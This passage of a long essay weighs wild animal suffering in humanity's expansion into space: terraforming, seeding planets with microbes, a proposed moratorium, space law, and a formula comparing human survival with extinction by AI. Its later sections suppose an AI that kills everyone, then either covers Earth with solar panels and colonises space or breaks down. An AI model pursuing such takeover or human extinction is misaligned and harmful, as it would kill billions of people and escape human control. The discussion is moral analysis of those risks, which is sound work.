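The habitats might also have little wilderness. Their designers would pay for every square metre, and kbog expects them to choose organisms that serve human needs, such as algae that clean the air. Published designs for large habitats cover farming much more often than wildlife. The animals inside might therefore be farmed, and a future with many habitats could contain a great deal of suffering that isn't wild animal suffering. Tomasik mostly agrees with the researcher Jacy Reese Anthis that farming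 is a closer model than nature for most future suffering.

Economic growth could reduce the number of wild animals. On Earth, people already replace forests with fields. kbog expects them to keep replacing wild ecosystems with more useful ones until only parks are left, although he says greening deserts and polar regions might increase wildlife for a while. The same could happen on other planets with life if people settled them. If machines took over Earth and covered it with solar panels and data centres, wild animals might disappear here without appearing anywhere else.

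Tomasik, who helped raise concern about spreading wildlife, accepts much of this. In a comment on kbog's essay, he wrote that terraforming and panspermia, if they occur at all, would be "relatively brief preludes to a much larger and longer artificial future". He discusses them partly because they are less strange than the alternatives and people already debate them. He worries more about digital minds, which might include simulated animals. But detailed simulations of nature would use a lot of computing power, and anyone who wanted a convincing forest for a game could avoid most of that computation by not simulating the animals' inner lives.

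### Why people might keep wild places anyway

The case for a mostly artificial future is persuasive about wildlife's share of that future but much less so about the number of animals, because even a tiny share of the galaxy could hold a huge number of them. If people or machines used 99.999% of the galaxy's 300 million habitable planets for other things, 3,000 would be left over. Even at a tenth of Earth's density, those planets together would have 300 times as much wildlife as Earth does now.

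The argument from efficiency also assumes that whoever controls a planet wants to get the most out of it. People often don't behave like that when they don't have to. Most cities keep their parks, even though they could build flats on them. Tomasik allows for an exception if the settlers have "extreme bio-nostalgic preferences", but the preferences wouldn't need to be extreme. If humans stay in control of advanced AI, many people might prefer a galaxy with people, trees and birds to one full of computers. Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of people which they would choose.

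Virtual forests might satisfy some of these people, and they would be cheaper and free of pests. Others would want real forests, just as some people pay to see wild lions when they could watch a film. A rich civilization could give both groups what they want, but its love of nature wouldn't guarantee that it treated the animals with concern.

Competition could remove the freedom to keep planets green for sentimental reasons. If rival groups raced to turn planets into computers or weapons, those that left their planets green might fall behind and lose them. A civilization with secure borders or a single government would have more of this freedom, so a peaceful future could contain more wild animals than a fiercely competitive one.

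Some planets may also have no better use, because they are too far away to trade with or have only materials that nobody needs. Even a faint preference for life over bare rock might lead someone to send microbes to them, since it would cost little. But people who value untouched places might want to leave these planets as they are.

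## Whether to seed other worlds now, later or never

A decision to launch a probe full of microbes is much harder to reverse than a decision to wait, and it gets harder to reverse as time passes. People who decide against a launch this year can still launch the probe next year.

The senders could still stop the probe for a while. At Voyager's speed it would take tens of thousands of years to reach even the nearest star, so a faster ship could get there first and intercept it. This would work only if the senders had recorded where they aimed and somebody still existed who wanted to stop it. Once the microbes had spread through a planet's seas and rocks, removing them would mean finding every living cell, and on Earth bacteria live kilometres underground. The "kill switch" that McKay, Davies and Worden considered might help at first. But it wouldn't help the microbes survive, so over millions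 of years mutations would probably disable it in some of them, and those would survive the signal and multiply.

If animals had evolved by then, ending the biosphere would also mean killing them, which many people who had opposed creating them would refuse to do. Some of the animals' descendants might become intelligent and repeat the mistake by seeding other planets.

Waiting has irreversible downsides too. Humanity might die out before it acts, and some planets will move out of reach. Whether to wait depends on how large these downsides are compared with what people could learn in the meantime.

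### The proposed moratorium

Soryl and Sandberg call for a temporary moratorium because of uncertainty about both facts and values, the risk that a launch can't be undone, and the lack of global coordination over space technology. In a passage that Centauri Dreams quotes, they apply the moratorium to "the development of panspermia technologies" as well as to launches.

The moratorium would be hard to put into practice, because most of the technology has other uses. Engineers want light sails for scientific probes, and Pioneer Labs is already engineering hardy microbes for Mars. A ban on sending live organisms towards other stars would be easier to define and would still prevent the irreversible step. The moratorium also covers only directed panspermia, so terraforming Mars and stocking a habitat with rabbits could go ahead, though Soryl and Sandberg hope the debate will make people more aware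 of the suffering that other space missions might cause.

They would end the moratorium once there is a clear strategy for seeding planets without risking astronomical suffering, widespread agreement among people interested in the long-term value of space, and a way to predict the long-term outcomes. Read strictly, the last condition may be impossible to meet, because nobody can predict what will evolve from a bacterium over a billion years. The temporary moratorium would then become permanent. Sivula asks for more attainable research into whether suffering prevails in nature on Earth, whether it would prevail on a seeded planet, and whether people could seed planets in a way that reduces the risk. Biologists can make progress on the first question, but the second may stay open until someone finds another planet with animals.

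Under O'Brien's argument from the duties of creators, the senders would have to provide caretakers, presumably machines, that could manage a biosphere for as long as it had animals. No finding about the balance of happiness and suffering could meet this condition. But a civilization with such caretakers could build managed habitats or bring over animals it had chosen, so it would have little reason to start with bacteria and wait. On this view, postponing the seeding of other worlds with unaccompanied microbes would probably mean never doing it.

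Centauri Dreams compares the question to the dispute over sending messages to possible aliens, where people also disagree about whether to act without a consensus on the risk. Unlike people who fear a hostile reply to such a message, the animals that would live on a seeded planet cannot object beforehand.

### What a year's delay costs

Sandberg wants to wait for now but warns that humanity is under "cosmic time pressure". The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, called the event horizon. Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed it, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025). As Centauri Dreams reports, Soryl and Sandberg calculate that about three more galaxies slip out of reach every year, and with them about a billion potentially habitable planets.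 (Three galaxies with 300 million such planets each, the common estimate for ours, would have 900 million.)

A billion planets a year sounds like an emergency, but it is a tiny share of what remains. A video script by Rational Animations, based on a paper by Stuart Armstrong and Sandberg, puts the number of reachable galaxies at up to four billion. The share lost each year is then

$$\frac{3}{4\times10^{9}} = 7.5\times10^{-10}$$

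or about one galaxy in 1.3 billion. A century's delay would lose 300 galaxies, about one in 13 million. At the same rate, even a million years would cost less than 0.1% of them. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that our radio signals will eventually pass some 2 × 10²¹ stars. That is enough for 10 billion galaxies of 200 billion stars each, so the share lost may be smaller still. Someone who simply wants as many good planets as possible should therefore accept a century's delay if it improves the chance of getting the decision right by more than about one in 13 million.

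Only a craft travelling at nearly the speed of light could get to the galaxies that are about to move out of reach. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) explains that a craft must travel faster than $H_0 r$ to gain on a galaxy at distance $r$. Here $H_0$ is the expansion rate of the universe, about 70 kilometres per second for every 3.26 million light years. At Voyager's 17 kilometres per second, a probe could gain on objects only within about 800,000 light years, and our large neighbour Andromeda is about three times as far away. A container of spores launched today would therefore never reach any of the galaxies lost this year, so delaying the launch would not forfeit any of them. Its realistic targets are in our own galaxy, which gravity holds together despite the expansion.

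### If humanity may not last

Extinction is a much better reason to hurry. Sivula quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance that humanity won't survive the next century. That is about two million times the share of galaxies humanity would lose by waiting a century. Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, thinks it would be wrong to put the total risk of an existential catastrophe below 25%. His definition includes disasters that permanently ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone. Both estimates are judgements about something that has never happened, but they come from people who have studied the subject for years.

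Mautner and Matloff noted that the technology that makes seeding possible also creates the dangers that may make it desirable. Sivula doubts that another species would seed other worlds if humans died out. Human-level intelligence might not evolve again, and a species that had it might never build spacecraft or might not care about seeding.

A simple model shows how much this should matter. Let $p$ be the probability that seeding is good, and count a good outcome as +1 and a bad one as −1. Seeding now has an expected value of $p-(1-p)$, or $2p-1$. Suppose instead that people spend a century on research that settles the question, and then seed only if the answer is favourable. If $s$ is the chance that humanity is still able to launch by then, waiting is worth $sp$. It is the better choice when

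$$sp > 2p-1, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < \frac{1}{2-s}$$

With Ord's estimate, $s$ is 5/6, so people should seed now only if they are already more than 86% confident that seeding is good. If humanity had an even chance of lasting the century, the threshold would be 67%.

The model makes waiting look better than it is because it treats the research as certain to succeed. If the research has only a 1 in 10 chance of settling the question, and people otherwise go ahead knowing no more than they do now, the threshold under Ord's estimate falls from 86% to 60%. But for someone who thinks a bad outcome would be three times as bad as a good one would be good, the original 86% threshold rises to about 95%.

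When good and bad outcomes count equally, the threshold never falls below 50%, however likely extinction becomes. If humanity were certain to die out tomorrow, waiting would be worthless, but launching would still be a mistake for anyone who expected suffering to prevail. Extinction would not improve the animals' lives and may make them worse, since humans are the only known candidates to look after them. It would also leave nobody to stop the probe or correct the mistake.

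For a biocentrist who gives suffering little weight, $p$ is close to 1 and the danger of extinction is a strong reason to launch soon. But most disasters that could kill all humans, such as a pandemic, would end the chance to spread life to another world while leaving bacteria and many animals alive on Earth, perhaps for another billion years.

The exceptional case is a disaster certain to sterilise Earth. Koberlein (2025), in *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, suggests that people who value the diversity of life might approve of seeding as a last resort but object to it as a means of expansion, because it could contaminate living worlds. Sivula reports that the philosopher Tony Milligan would require senders to know that their bacteria pose no significant threat, but would relax this requirement if the danger to humanity grew. Koberlein and Milligan were thinking mainly of threats to alien life.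 Animals starving on a seeded world would suffer just as much if the launch had been a last resort.

Seeding other worlds as a last resort would require someone to build the probes in advance and keep them ready, which the proposed moratorium on development would forbid. A stockpile would also make it easier for its owner to launch without waiting for a disaster.

### When anyone can launch

Sandberg expects that small nations and wealthy individuals will soon be able to send microbes to other stars. Any one of them could then do it alone, although debates about seeding often treat it as a choice humanity will make together.

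Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Tom Douglas named this danger in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), which considers a group whose members can each take an action that affects all the others. Every member wants what is best for everyone, but each has to judge whether the action is a good idea. If they all act on their own judgement, the action will happen more often than it should, because one overly optimistic member is enough to make it happen.

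Suppose that seeding would in fact be bad, that ten actors are able to do it, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it good. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one of them launches is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

or 65%, although each of them is right nine times out of ten. With fifty actors it would be over 99%. If the ten actors voted and launched only with a majority, the chance would be about 1 in 7,000.

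Their judgements wouldn't be fully independent, because they would read the same papers and talk to the same scientists. If they always agreed, the chance would be only 10%. The actual chance is probably somewhere in between, but it still grows as launches become cheaper and more people can afford one.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the published version of the paper, proposes a principle that would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. They might instead follow a vote or defer to what most of the others think. A critic replies in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* that even Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support the principle. Plenty of good ideas began with someone who ignored the majority. This is a fair objection to applying the principle everywhere, but it has less force in the case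 of seeding. Others can refute an unpopular theory after a dissenter publishes it, but they had to live with the rabbits that settlers released in Australia, and a seeded planet would be much harder to clear than Australia.

The model also assumes that everyone shares the same goal and that some make mistakes. A biocentrist, however, may launch a probe knowing that the animals will suffer. Better information wouldn't stop her, and she could reasonably ask why a majority with different values should decide. But the effects would last for billions of years whether they are good or bad, which is a good reason to seek wide agreement first.

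### What the law protects

Space law already restricts the spread of microbes, though for other reasons. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to avoid "harmful contamination" of celestial bodies when they explore space. Article VI makes each state responsible for what its companies and citizens do in space, and requires it to authorise and continually supervise their activities. A billionaire who wanted to seed a planet would therefore need a government's permission, but might look for a government with lax oversight.

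The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, publishes a planetary protection policy to help states comply with the treaty. COSPAR (2026) describes the policy as voluntary and not legally binding. It aims to keep contamination from spoiling research into the origin and evolution of life, and to protect Earth from anything dangerous in returning spacecraft. Strict protection of other worlds has a time limit because its purpose is to protect research. A lander covered in bacteria could lead scientists to mistake Earth life for Martian life, but this matters less once they have finished looking for life there. COSPAR sets the period at 50 years from launch for missions to Mars and 1,000 years for icy worlds such as Europa, a moon of Jupiter.

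*Space Research Ethics* points out that COSPAR judges missions mainly by their effect on research into life beyond Earth and doesn't offer a full ethical evaluation. COSPAR's standards don't consider animal welfare, so a mission could meet all of them and still start a biosphere full of suffering, as long as scientists were no longer interested in the planet.

The policy doesn't clearly reach other solar systems either. COSPAR asks everyone who sends missions beyond Earth orbit to take precautions, but bases these on what a world could teach us about life in our own solar system. The treaty covers outer space and celestial bodies without naming a boundary, so it arguably applies to planets around other stars, but a sender could answer that adding bacteria to a lifeless planet harms nothing. Gros has argued for treating such planets differently from those in our solar system. The forum post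 *Space ports must be locked down* argues instead that Article IX already prohibits every form of harmful contamination, and demands a lockdown until the risk of spreading suffering is under control. The lockdown would stop weather satellites as well as panspermia probes, and the legal argument for it still depends on what counts as harmful.

Enforcement of COSPAR's rules is weak. COSPAR can't fine anyone or stop a launch, so it relies on governments and their space agencies. Grob and colleagues complained in a 2019 paper that companies seemed to ignore the rules without consequences. A government could require a cargo inspection before licensing a launch, but an inspector could easily miss a kilogram of dried spores on a large spacecraft.

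Recent changes have not filled these gaps. The version of the policy COSPAR approved in November 2025 and published in January 2026 adds rules for icy worlds. Planners must now consider whether their craft could carry microbes to places warmer than −28°C, because no known organism from Earth can reproduce below that temperature. The Royal Society's theme issue *Planetary Protection for sustainable space exploration* (2026) says that COSPAR is also adapting the policy to new spacefaring nations and private companies. That could eventually make the policy more relevant to private seeders.

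US planetary protection rules for Mars are unsettled. Benardini, Lalime and colleagues (2026), in *NASA Office of Planetary Protection Update and Status*, list NASA's directive on biological protection for human missions to Mars as cancelled. They say the requirements for robotic missions expire on 24 September 2026, so those will lapse unless NASA renews or replaces them. They still call contamination a high priority in planning for Mars. COSPAR maintains that human missions don't justify relaxing the goals of protection, though it accepts that astronauts can't do all their work in sealed systems. Once people live on Mars, it will be practically impossible to keep their microbes off the planet.

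### Research, early discussion and wider concern

Researcher Saulius Šimčikas suggests lobbying to extend the contamination rules to other solar systems. Advocates could argue that seeding would confuse later searches for alien life, so governments wouldn't have to agree about animal suffering first. This is probably the easiest way to get a legal ban. But a rule that protects science may lapse when the science is finished, as COSPAR's time limits show, and the animals would need protection for much longer.

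He also recommends discussing the animals with people who plan for space before their plans are settled. This seems most useful for terraforming and habitats, where planners could leave animals out or choose them carefully. He is less convinced that practical research on wild animal welfare is urgent for such projects, because later researchers will have better tools and will know what the settlers intend. That is reasonable for a forest on Mars that is thousands of years away. But a panspermia launch could come within decades, and people would need the research to decide whether to end the moratorium. The research would also be useful whether or not it supported seeding, unlike a campaign for or against it.

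Wider concern for animals could also help, perhaps more than it would on Earth, because leaving a planet lifeless doesn't require anyone to accept gene drives or birth control for deer. But Šimčikas notes that advocates for wild animals could make seeding more likely by attacking the idea that people should leave nature untouched. They often attack it because it discourages people from helping wild animals, but it also makes people reluctant to contaminate other planets.

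He also worries that publicity could backfire, because a few of the people who hear about seeding planets may decide to try it, however good the arguments against it. He was unsure whether to publish his own article, and he suggests starting with academic papers and talks to small audiences.

The arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse gives a rough test of this worry. Suppose a public debate doubles the number of capable actors who seriously consider seeding from ten to twenty, but makes each less likely to misjudge it. If each actor's chance of error falls from 10% to 4%, the chance that somebody launches drops from 65% to 56%. If it falls only to 6%, the chance of a launch rises to 71%. Publicity that doubles the number of potential senders therefore has to cut their error rate roughly in half to keep the chance of a launch from rising.

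Keeping quiet about seeding has become less useful because popular science sites have already described how to seed the galaxy, often saying little about what might evolve there. A wealthy enthusiast can easily find the idea without hearing it from critics. It seems better for critics to put their objections beside the proposals, where potential senders will see them, than to stay silent. A campaign against seeding that introduced the idea to millions of people would be harder to justify.

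## What this implies for the value of preventing extinction by AI

The best-known pessimists about humanity spreading wild animal suffering across the galaxy reject the idea that we should therefore be indifferent to AI killing everyone first. Killing everyone would be a terrible wrong, and it might not reduce suffering. The animals on Earth might go on living as they do now, or the AI might expand into space itself. Judging what extinction by AI would mean for animals requires comparing a future with surviving humans to whatever would replace it.

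### What would take humanity's place

An AI system that killed everyone and kept growing would probably also destroy most of Earth's wildlife, by covering the land with solar panels and factories. *Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored*, a forum post, points out that if AI controlled the Earth and didn't recreate animals, animal welfare here would be neither good nor bad. According to the post, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky predicts this outcome in his doom scenarios. The writer asked people in AI safety how many other experts predict the same, but has no estimate so far.

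An AI that caused human extinction would have little use for forests on other planets, though it might conceivably plant some. Developers train AI on human writing, which is full of affection for nature, so a system with a distorted version of human goals might pursue living planets as a goal in themselves.

An AI that drove humanity extinct could also cause suffering without spreading wildlife. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) considers an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He expects it to need scientists, engineers and maintenance robots, some of them perhaps sentient, and thinks it would experiment on living creatures. He thinks some such AIs would cause much more suffering than a humane AI, and others would cause less.

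An AI might also kill everyone and then break down. It could design a lethal virus, for example, without being able to run the power stations it depended on. Tomasik finds it hard to see how anything short of a general intelligence could cause human extinction, and a general intelligence would presumably keep the people who maintained it alive until it could replace them. But it might misjudge this and kill them too soon, or people might use a much narrower system to design the virus.

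Wild animals would then live on without us. O'Brien (2024) calls their suffering a persistent state, meaning one that will probably last a very long time once it exists. Animals have already survived several mass extinctions, and he expects their suffering to continue for as long as Earth is habitable, perhaps another billion years. The number of wild animals might not change much. The forum post cites a cautious estimate by Tomasik that humans have reduced it by only 5 or 10%. Farmed animals would mostly die out or turn feral. Another species that builds farms and rockets could also evolve within a billion years.

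### A formula for the difference

Let $D$ be the value of the future if humans survive, minus its value if AI kills them all. When $D$ is positive, survival is better. Then

$$D = H - W(p-u) - E(s-a)$$

The letters on the right stand for the following:

- $H$ is the value of everything other than wild animals in the surviving future, minus the value of the same things in the other future.
- $W$ is how bad it would be to have unmanaged wildlife on a large scale beyond Earth. This happens with probability $p$ if humans survive and $u$ if they don't.
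- $E$ is how bad it would be for wild suffering on Earth to continue for as long as it can. This happens with probability $s$ if humans survive and $a$ if AI kills them.

An AI that expands has a low $a$, because it would probably destroy Earth's wildlife. An AI that breaks down has an $a$ close to 1 and a $u$ close to 0. Nobody knows which kind would cause extinction, so $u$ and $a$ are averages over both.

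The numbers below are only illustrative. Let $E$ be 1, where one unit is the badness of a billion years of wild suffering on Earth. Let $W$ be 100, which is equivalent to a hundred planets being as wild as Earth for the same length of time. Let $s$ be 0.5, so survivors have an even chance of ending wild suffering on Earth, either by helping the animals or by replacing their habitats.

Suppose first that survivors have a 5% chance of spreading wildlife on this scale, and that the AI would probably expand, with $u$ at 1% and $a$ at 20%. Then

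$$D = H - 100(0.05-0.01) - (0.5-0.2) = H - 4.3$$

Now suppose that survivors have only a 0.2% chance of spreading wildlife and that the AI would break down, so that $u$ is 0 and $a$ is 1. Then

$$D = H - 100(0.002-0) - (0.5-1) = H + 0.3$$

If $H$ were zero, survival would be worse in the first case and better in the second. The two cases differ in both the kind of AI and what survivors do, so it helps to vary one at a time.

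| Chance that survivors spread wildlife | AI that expands ($u$ = 0.01, $a$ = 0.2) | AI that breaks down ($u$ = 0, $a$ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $H$ − 4.3 | $H$ − 4.5 |
| 0.2% | $H$ + 0.5 | $H$ + 0.3 |

The sign changes between the rows but not the columns. With these numbers, what survivors would do matters much more than which kind of AI would replace them. However, the bottom-left figure depends heavily on whether the expanding AI might spread wildlife. If it were certain not to, $H$ + 0.5 would become $H$ − 0.5, because only survivors might then spread wildlife.

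Leaving $H$ aside, survival is better for wild animals when

$$W(p-u) < E(a-s)$$

If the AI would break down, human survival would be better for wild animals only if survivors had less than a 0.5% chance of spreading wildlife to a hundred planets. This limit falls to about 1 in 600,000 for the largest scale of terraforming considered earlier, with 300,000 times Earth's present wildlife. If people would only ever terraform Mars and give it a twentieth as much wildlife as Earth, survival would be better for wild animals even if they were certain to do it.

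The probability $x$ that AI will kill everyone doesn't appear in the formula. The expected value of the future is the value of survival minus $xD$, so cutting $x$ from 20% to 10% adds $0.1D$, and cutting it from 2% to 1% adds $0.01D$. A higher risk leaves more to gain or lose, but it doesn't change whether $D$ is positive or negative. Two people can agree that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone and still disagree about whether preventing this would be good for animals.

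### Leaving animals out

Many longtermists in effect set $W$ and $E$ to zero, so that $D$ is just $H$. O'Brien complains that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's best-known paper on longtermism doesn't mention animals as a concern. Toby Ord does mention them, but he thinks in terms of species. He suggests that humans could carry some to other planets before Earth becomes uninhabitable, which would raise $p$.

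The philosopher Nick Beckstead has given a reason for the neglect. A person you help today may go on to help others, and the benefits can build up for centuries, while a hen given a painkiller does nothing further for the future. O'Brien accepts that this may be true of the hen. But ending factory farming would spare animals for as long as it would otherwise have lasted. Keeping wildlife off a planet would likewise spare animals for as long as wildlife would otherwise have lived there.

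Horta and Rozas think the neglect of animals rests on a bad definition of longtermism. A longtermist only has to believe that people can influence the distant future and that what happens then is very important. Neither belief is limited to humans, so a longtermist who thinks animals matter somewhat, even if less than people, has to consider them too. This seems right, and animals are hard to treat as negligible when there are, by O'Brien's count, at least a thousand wild vertebrates for every human.

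Human survival could be good or bad for wild animals. O'Brien thinks human extinction would be bad for them because it would remove the only creatures who might one day help them. He also thinks surviving humans could make things far worse by spreading nature beyond Earth. He therefore recommends both reducing existential risk and passing strict laws against spreading life.

Those two recommendations fit together only if the laws work well enough. Suppose the alternative to human survival is a broken-down AI, and surviving humans have a 10% chance of ending wild suffering on Earth. If every new wild planet is as bad as Earth, survival then helps wild animals only if humans add less than a tenth of a planet on average. Under the invented probabilities used earlier, the three smaller ways of spreading animals add just under that in total. A one-in-a-thousand chance of terraforming three million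 planets adds 3,000 planets on average.

### The rest of the future

$H$ includes future people, farmed animals and any machine minds, which could make up a much larger share of the future than wildlife. It may also include value that isn't anyone's welfare. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo describes recent theorists who think humanity's existence has value of its own, so extinction would be a loss beyond the happy lives it prevents.

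O'Brien's figures show roughly how large $H$ must be to change the answer. He assumes, very conservatively, that ten trillion wild animals die each year and that each suffers for one minute more than it enjoys. That is about 18 million years of suffering annually, or 18 quadrillion over a billion years. With the billion-year total as the unit, an $H$ of 4.3 is worth 78 quadrillion years, which ten billion people would live through in about 8 million years. This assumes that an ordinary year of human life makes up for a year of an animal starving or being eaten alive. If it takes a hundred human years instead, ten billion people would need about 800 million years.

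Farming could push $H$ in the other direction. O'Brien estimates that animals used for food endure about 16 billion years of suffering each year. At that rate, and using his lowest figures for wild animals, farms would cause as much suffering in 1.1 million years as nature does in a billion. With his higher estimate of a quadrillion wild deaths a year, it would take about 114 million years. So if survivors kept factory farms for long enough, their future could be worse for animals than a wild Earth, even if no wild animal ever left the planet.

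In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) made one of the fullest attempts to estimate the overall value of preventing extinction. They first imagined today's humans, farmed animals and wild animals spreading into space. The total was positive when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, because happy humans dominated, but negative when they used the square root of that number, because suffering wild animals then dominated.

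The choice of weights matters this much because it changes how many animals count for as much as a person. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a mouse brain about 70 million. One person therefore counts for as much as about 1,200 mice if weight is proportional to the number of neurons, but only about 35 if it is proportional to the square root of that number. The difference is larger for animals with fewer neurons, and no experiment shows which weighting is right.

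A more general argument is that future people may want what we would want after careful reflection, or things we're indifferent to, but are much less likely to want exactly what we think is terrible. Societies that build minds for pleasure should therefore be more common than ones that build them for agony, and future people with powerful tools should on the whole create more good than bad.

This is a fair reason to think that $H$ may be positive, but it gives very little evidence about $W$. Settlers who want a forest don't want fawns to starve, but the starvation comes with the forest. Brauner and Grosse-Holz recognise that harmful side effects could be devastating, especially for creatures that powerful people don't care about, and that evolution may have given animals more intense pain than pleasure. A future free of cruelty could therefore still go badly because of wild animal suffering.

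They also considered the case where humanity never leaves Earth. They thought most welfarists would then probably want to reduce extinction risk, because people would keep replacing habitats and might eventually help the remaining animals. Someone who thinks wild lives are good would object to the lost habitats. But with no animals on other worlds, $p$ is 0, which removes the pessimists' main worry.

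### If AI would colonise space anyway

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main conclusion is that efforts to prevent extinction from causes other than AI seem robustly positive. They argue this partly because work against pandemics and nuclear war also prevents smaller catastrophes, which could leave the survivors with worse values. They estimated that this benefit raises the long-term value of such work by about half. It hardly applies to work on AI, because they think a misaligned system is more likely to kill everyone than to cause a partial collapse.

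They argue differently about extinction by AI, because a misaligned AI would probably colonise space too, and it might create huge numbers of digital minds as tools without regard for how they feel. On nearly any moral view, it would be better for people with humane values to do the colonising. They therefore think preventing extinction by AI is probably good even by the standards of someone who gives suffering priority, has unusual values and doesn't expect to change them.

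This argument is somewhat persuasive for digital minds. It makes $H$ larger, because it means the galaxy would not stay empty without human expansion. But an AI that is indifferent to living things has no reason to surround itself with wild animals, whereas people who love nature do. So a future controlled by humans could be better overall than one controlled by AI, but worse for wild animals.

Tomasik is less confident about human expansion. He gives a probability of about 70% that colonising space would cause more suffering than it relieves, even if it were guided by something like human values. This estimate doesn't count happiness. He is also unsure how a paperclip-making AI would compare, and he lists its indifference as a danger.

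If an AI killed everyone and broke down, aliens might eventually settle our part of the universe instead. Tomasik considers a similar case with invented numbers, in which alien expansion is worth −1, and expansion from Earth is worth −0.5 if humane values remain in control and −1 if they don't. If both outcomes are equally likely, expansion from Earth is worth −0.75 on average. Expansion from Earth is then better than leaving space to others only if the chance that aliens would come is above 75%, and he finds it hard to be that sure. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept the same reasoning but expect it to shift pessimists considerably towards preventing extinction.

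### Whether survivors would use the option of relief

A hopeful reply to the pessimists is that survival keeps options open. If our descendants learn that wild animals' lives are bad, they can help those on Earth and leave other planets lifeless.

The value of an option depends on whether somebody would use it. In the case of the AI that breaks down, with a 0.2% chance of spreading wildlife, the favourable result of $H$ + 0.3 assumed a 50% chance of relief. Suppose instead that people have an 80% chance of becoming able to end wild suffering on Earth, but only a 10% chance of wanting to enough to do it. The chance of relief is then 8%, so $s$ is 0.92 and

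$$D = H - 0.2 + 0.08 = H - 0.12$$

With these figures, the chance of relief has to exceed 20% for human survival to be better for wild animals than human extinction. The British survey described earlier is not very encouraging, since people liked the idea of rescuing animals but were much less supportive of birth control and genetic changes.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out another problem with the option of not expanding. People careful enough to give up space for moral reasons would probably have treated its inhabitants fairly well if they had gone. The worst futures are those led by people or machines that wouldn't consider stopping. Suppose half of all futures have careful leaders, whose expansion would be worth −1, and half have indifferent leaders, whose expansion would be worth −10. The average loss is 5.5, and it would fall only to 5 if the careful leaders never expanded.

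Their model put the option's value at 0.07, assuming a 90% chance that the value of the future lies between −0.9 and 0.9. They call this fairly moderate and add that the figure depends on one's views. Tomasik is similarly doubtful, because he thinks future people who found a vast new source of computing power would mostly use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly.

Neither objection makes the option worthless. O'Brien thinks even a slim chance of relieving a billion years of suffering is enormously valuable, and after extinction by AI there may be nobody left to take that chance. Future people could also discover new forms of suffering and learn how to relieve them. But the chance of relief has to be weighed against the chance, which may also be slim, that people will spread nature to thousands of planets. The hopeful reply works only for people who expect survivors to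 relieve suffering more often, or on a larger scale, than they carelessly spread it.

### How the main moral views compare

People who agree on all the probabilities can still disagree about the value of survival, because they include different things in $H$, $W$ and $E$. The table gives rough verdicts.

| View | Compared with an AI that expands | Compared with an AI that breaks down |
|---|---|---|
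| **Classical utilitarian** | Survival is better if people would create more net happiness than the AI | Survival is better if people would add more happiness than suffering |
| **Suffering-focused** | Uncertain, since either could cause suffering on a vast scale | Survival may well be worse, unless people relieve more suffering than they cause |
| **Rights-based** | Killing everyone is wrong, whatever the sum | Killing everyone is wrong, whatever the sum |
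| **Biocentric** | Survival is much better if the AI would strip planets of life | Survival is better if people would spread or protect life, but worse if they would destroy more of it |

A classical utilitarian who thinks wild animals' lives are happy on the whole should make $W$ and $E$ negative, since wildlife would then be a benefit. Someone who thinks these lives are miserable may still want humanity to survive, because a civilization large enough to put wildlife on millions of planets could also create huge numbers of happy people or machines, so a large $W$ usually comes with a large $H$.

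*Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, a reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, discusses whether any amount of happiness could make up for the worst agony. For someone with a suffering-focused view who thinks it couldn't, most of what makes $H$ positive for other people no longer counts. That leaves the suffering that survivors would prevent, on Earth or elsewhere, and the suffering that an AI would cause if they were gone.

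Rights-based views, which don't add up lives in this way, hold that people have a claim not to be killed and that developers may not expose everyone to a serious risk of death without their consent. Some of these views also give animals rights. A person who accepts O'Brien's earlier argument about the duties of creators can say it is wrong both to build an AI that kills people and to seed a planet with animals that nobody will care for. She doesn't have to choose between these wrongs, because people can avoid both.

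A biocentrist might see an AI that turned living planets into factories as the worst thing that had ever happened. An AI that broke down after killing us would be far less bad, because the bacteria, forests and whales would survive, though Mautner would still mourn the end of any deliberate plan to fill the galaxy with life. A biocentrist who cares mainly about the Earth might think its forests would do better without us, but would still have all the ordinary reasons to oppose killing people.

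### Why pessimists don't favour extinction

Concern for animals is one of two main sources of arguments that human extinction could be desirable, according to Qureshi and Wiblin's summary of an interview with the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. They add that there are several complications. Pessimists have at least three good reasons not to favour extinction even if $D$ is negative.

One reason to prevent extinction by AI is that it would cause billions of people who are already alive to die early. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* makes this point for anyone who sees little value in creating new happy people, since these deaths would matter even if future generations counted for nothing. With 8 billion people alive, cutting the risk by one percentage point prevents 80 million deaths on average.

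The formula accounts poorly for the wrong of murdering everyone on Earth. If everyone lost 40 years of life, the total would be 320 billion years, or about 0.00002 of the units based on O'Brien's figures. A calculation that gives these deaths so little weight leaves out most of what people find wrong with murder. A strict consequentialist may accept the small number, but most people will conclude that it is wrong to do some things to others, even for a better total.

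A strict consequentialist still has to deal with uncertainty. In the table of results, $D$ changed sign when the chance of spreading wildlife fell from 5% to 0.2%, and nobody can tell those two probabilities apart for events thousands of years away. The sign can also depend on the neuron count assumed for a mouse and on whether animals are weighted by neuron count or by its square root. Nobody should do something irreversible to everyone based on an estimate this uncertain. A failed attempt at extinction could also leave a poorer, more violent civilization, which might then expand into space with less concern for animals than ours has.

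Tomasik's main reason is cooperation. Many people care deeply about humanity's survival, and he thinks those who want to stop expansion would almost certainly lose. He recommends a compromise in which they accept expansion, and its supporters take more care to prevent suffering. Suppose opponents had a 1% chance of stopping expansion completely, or a 30% chance of a deal that cut the resulting suffering by a fifth. On average, the first would prevent 1% of the suffering and the second 6%. (These numbers are invented too.)

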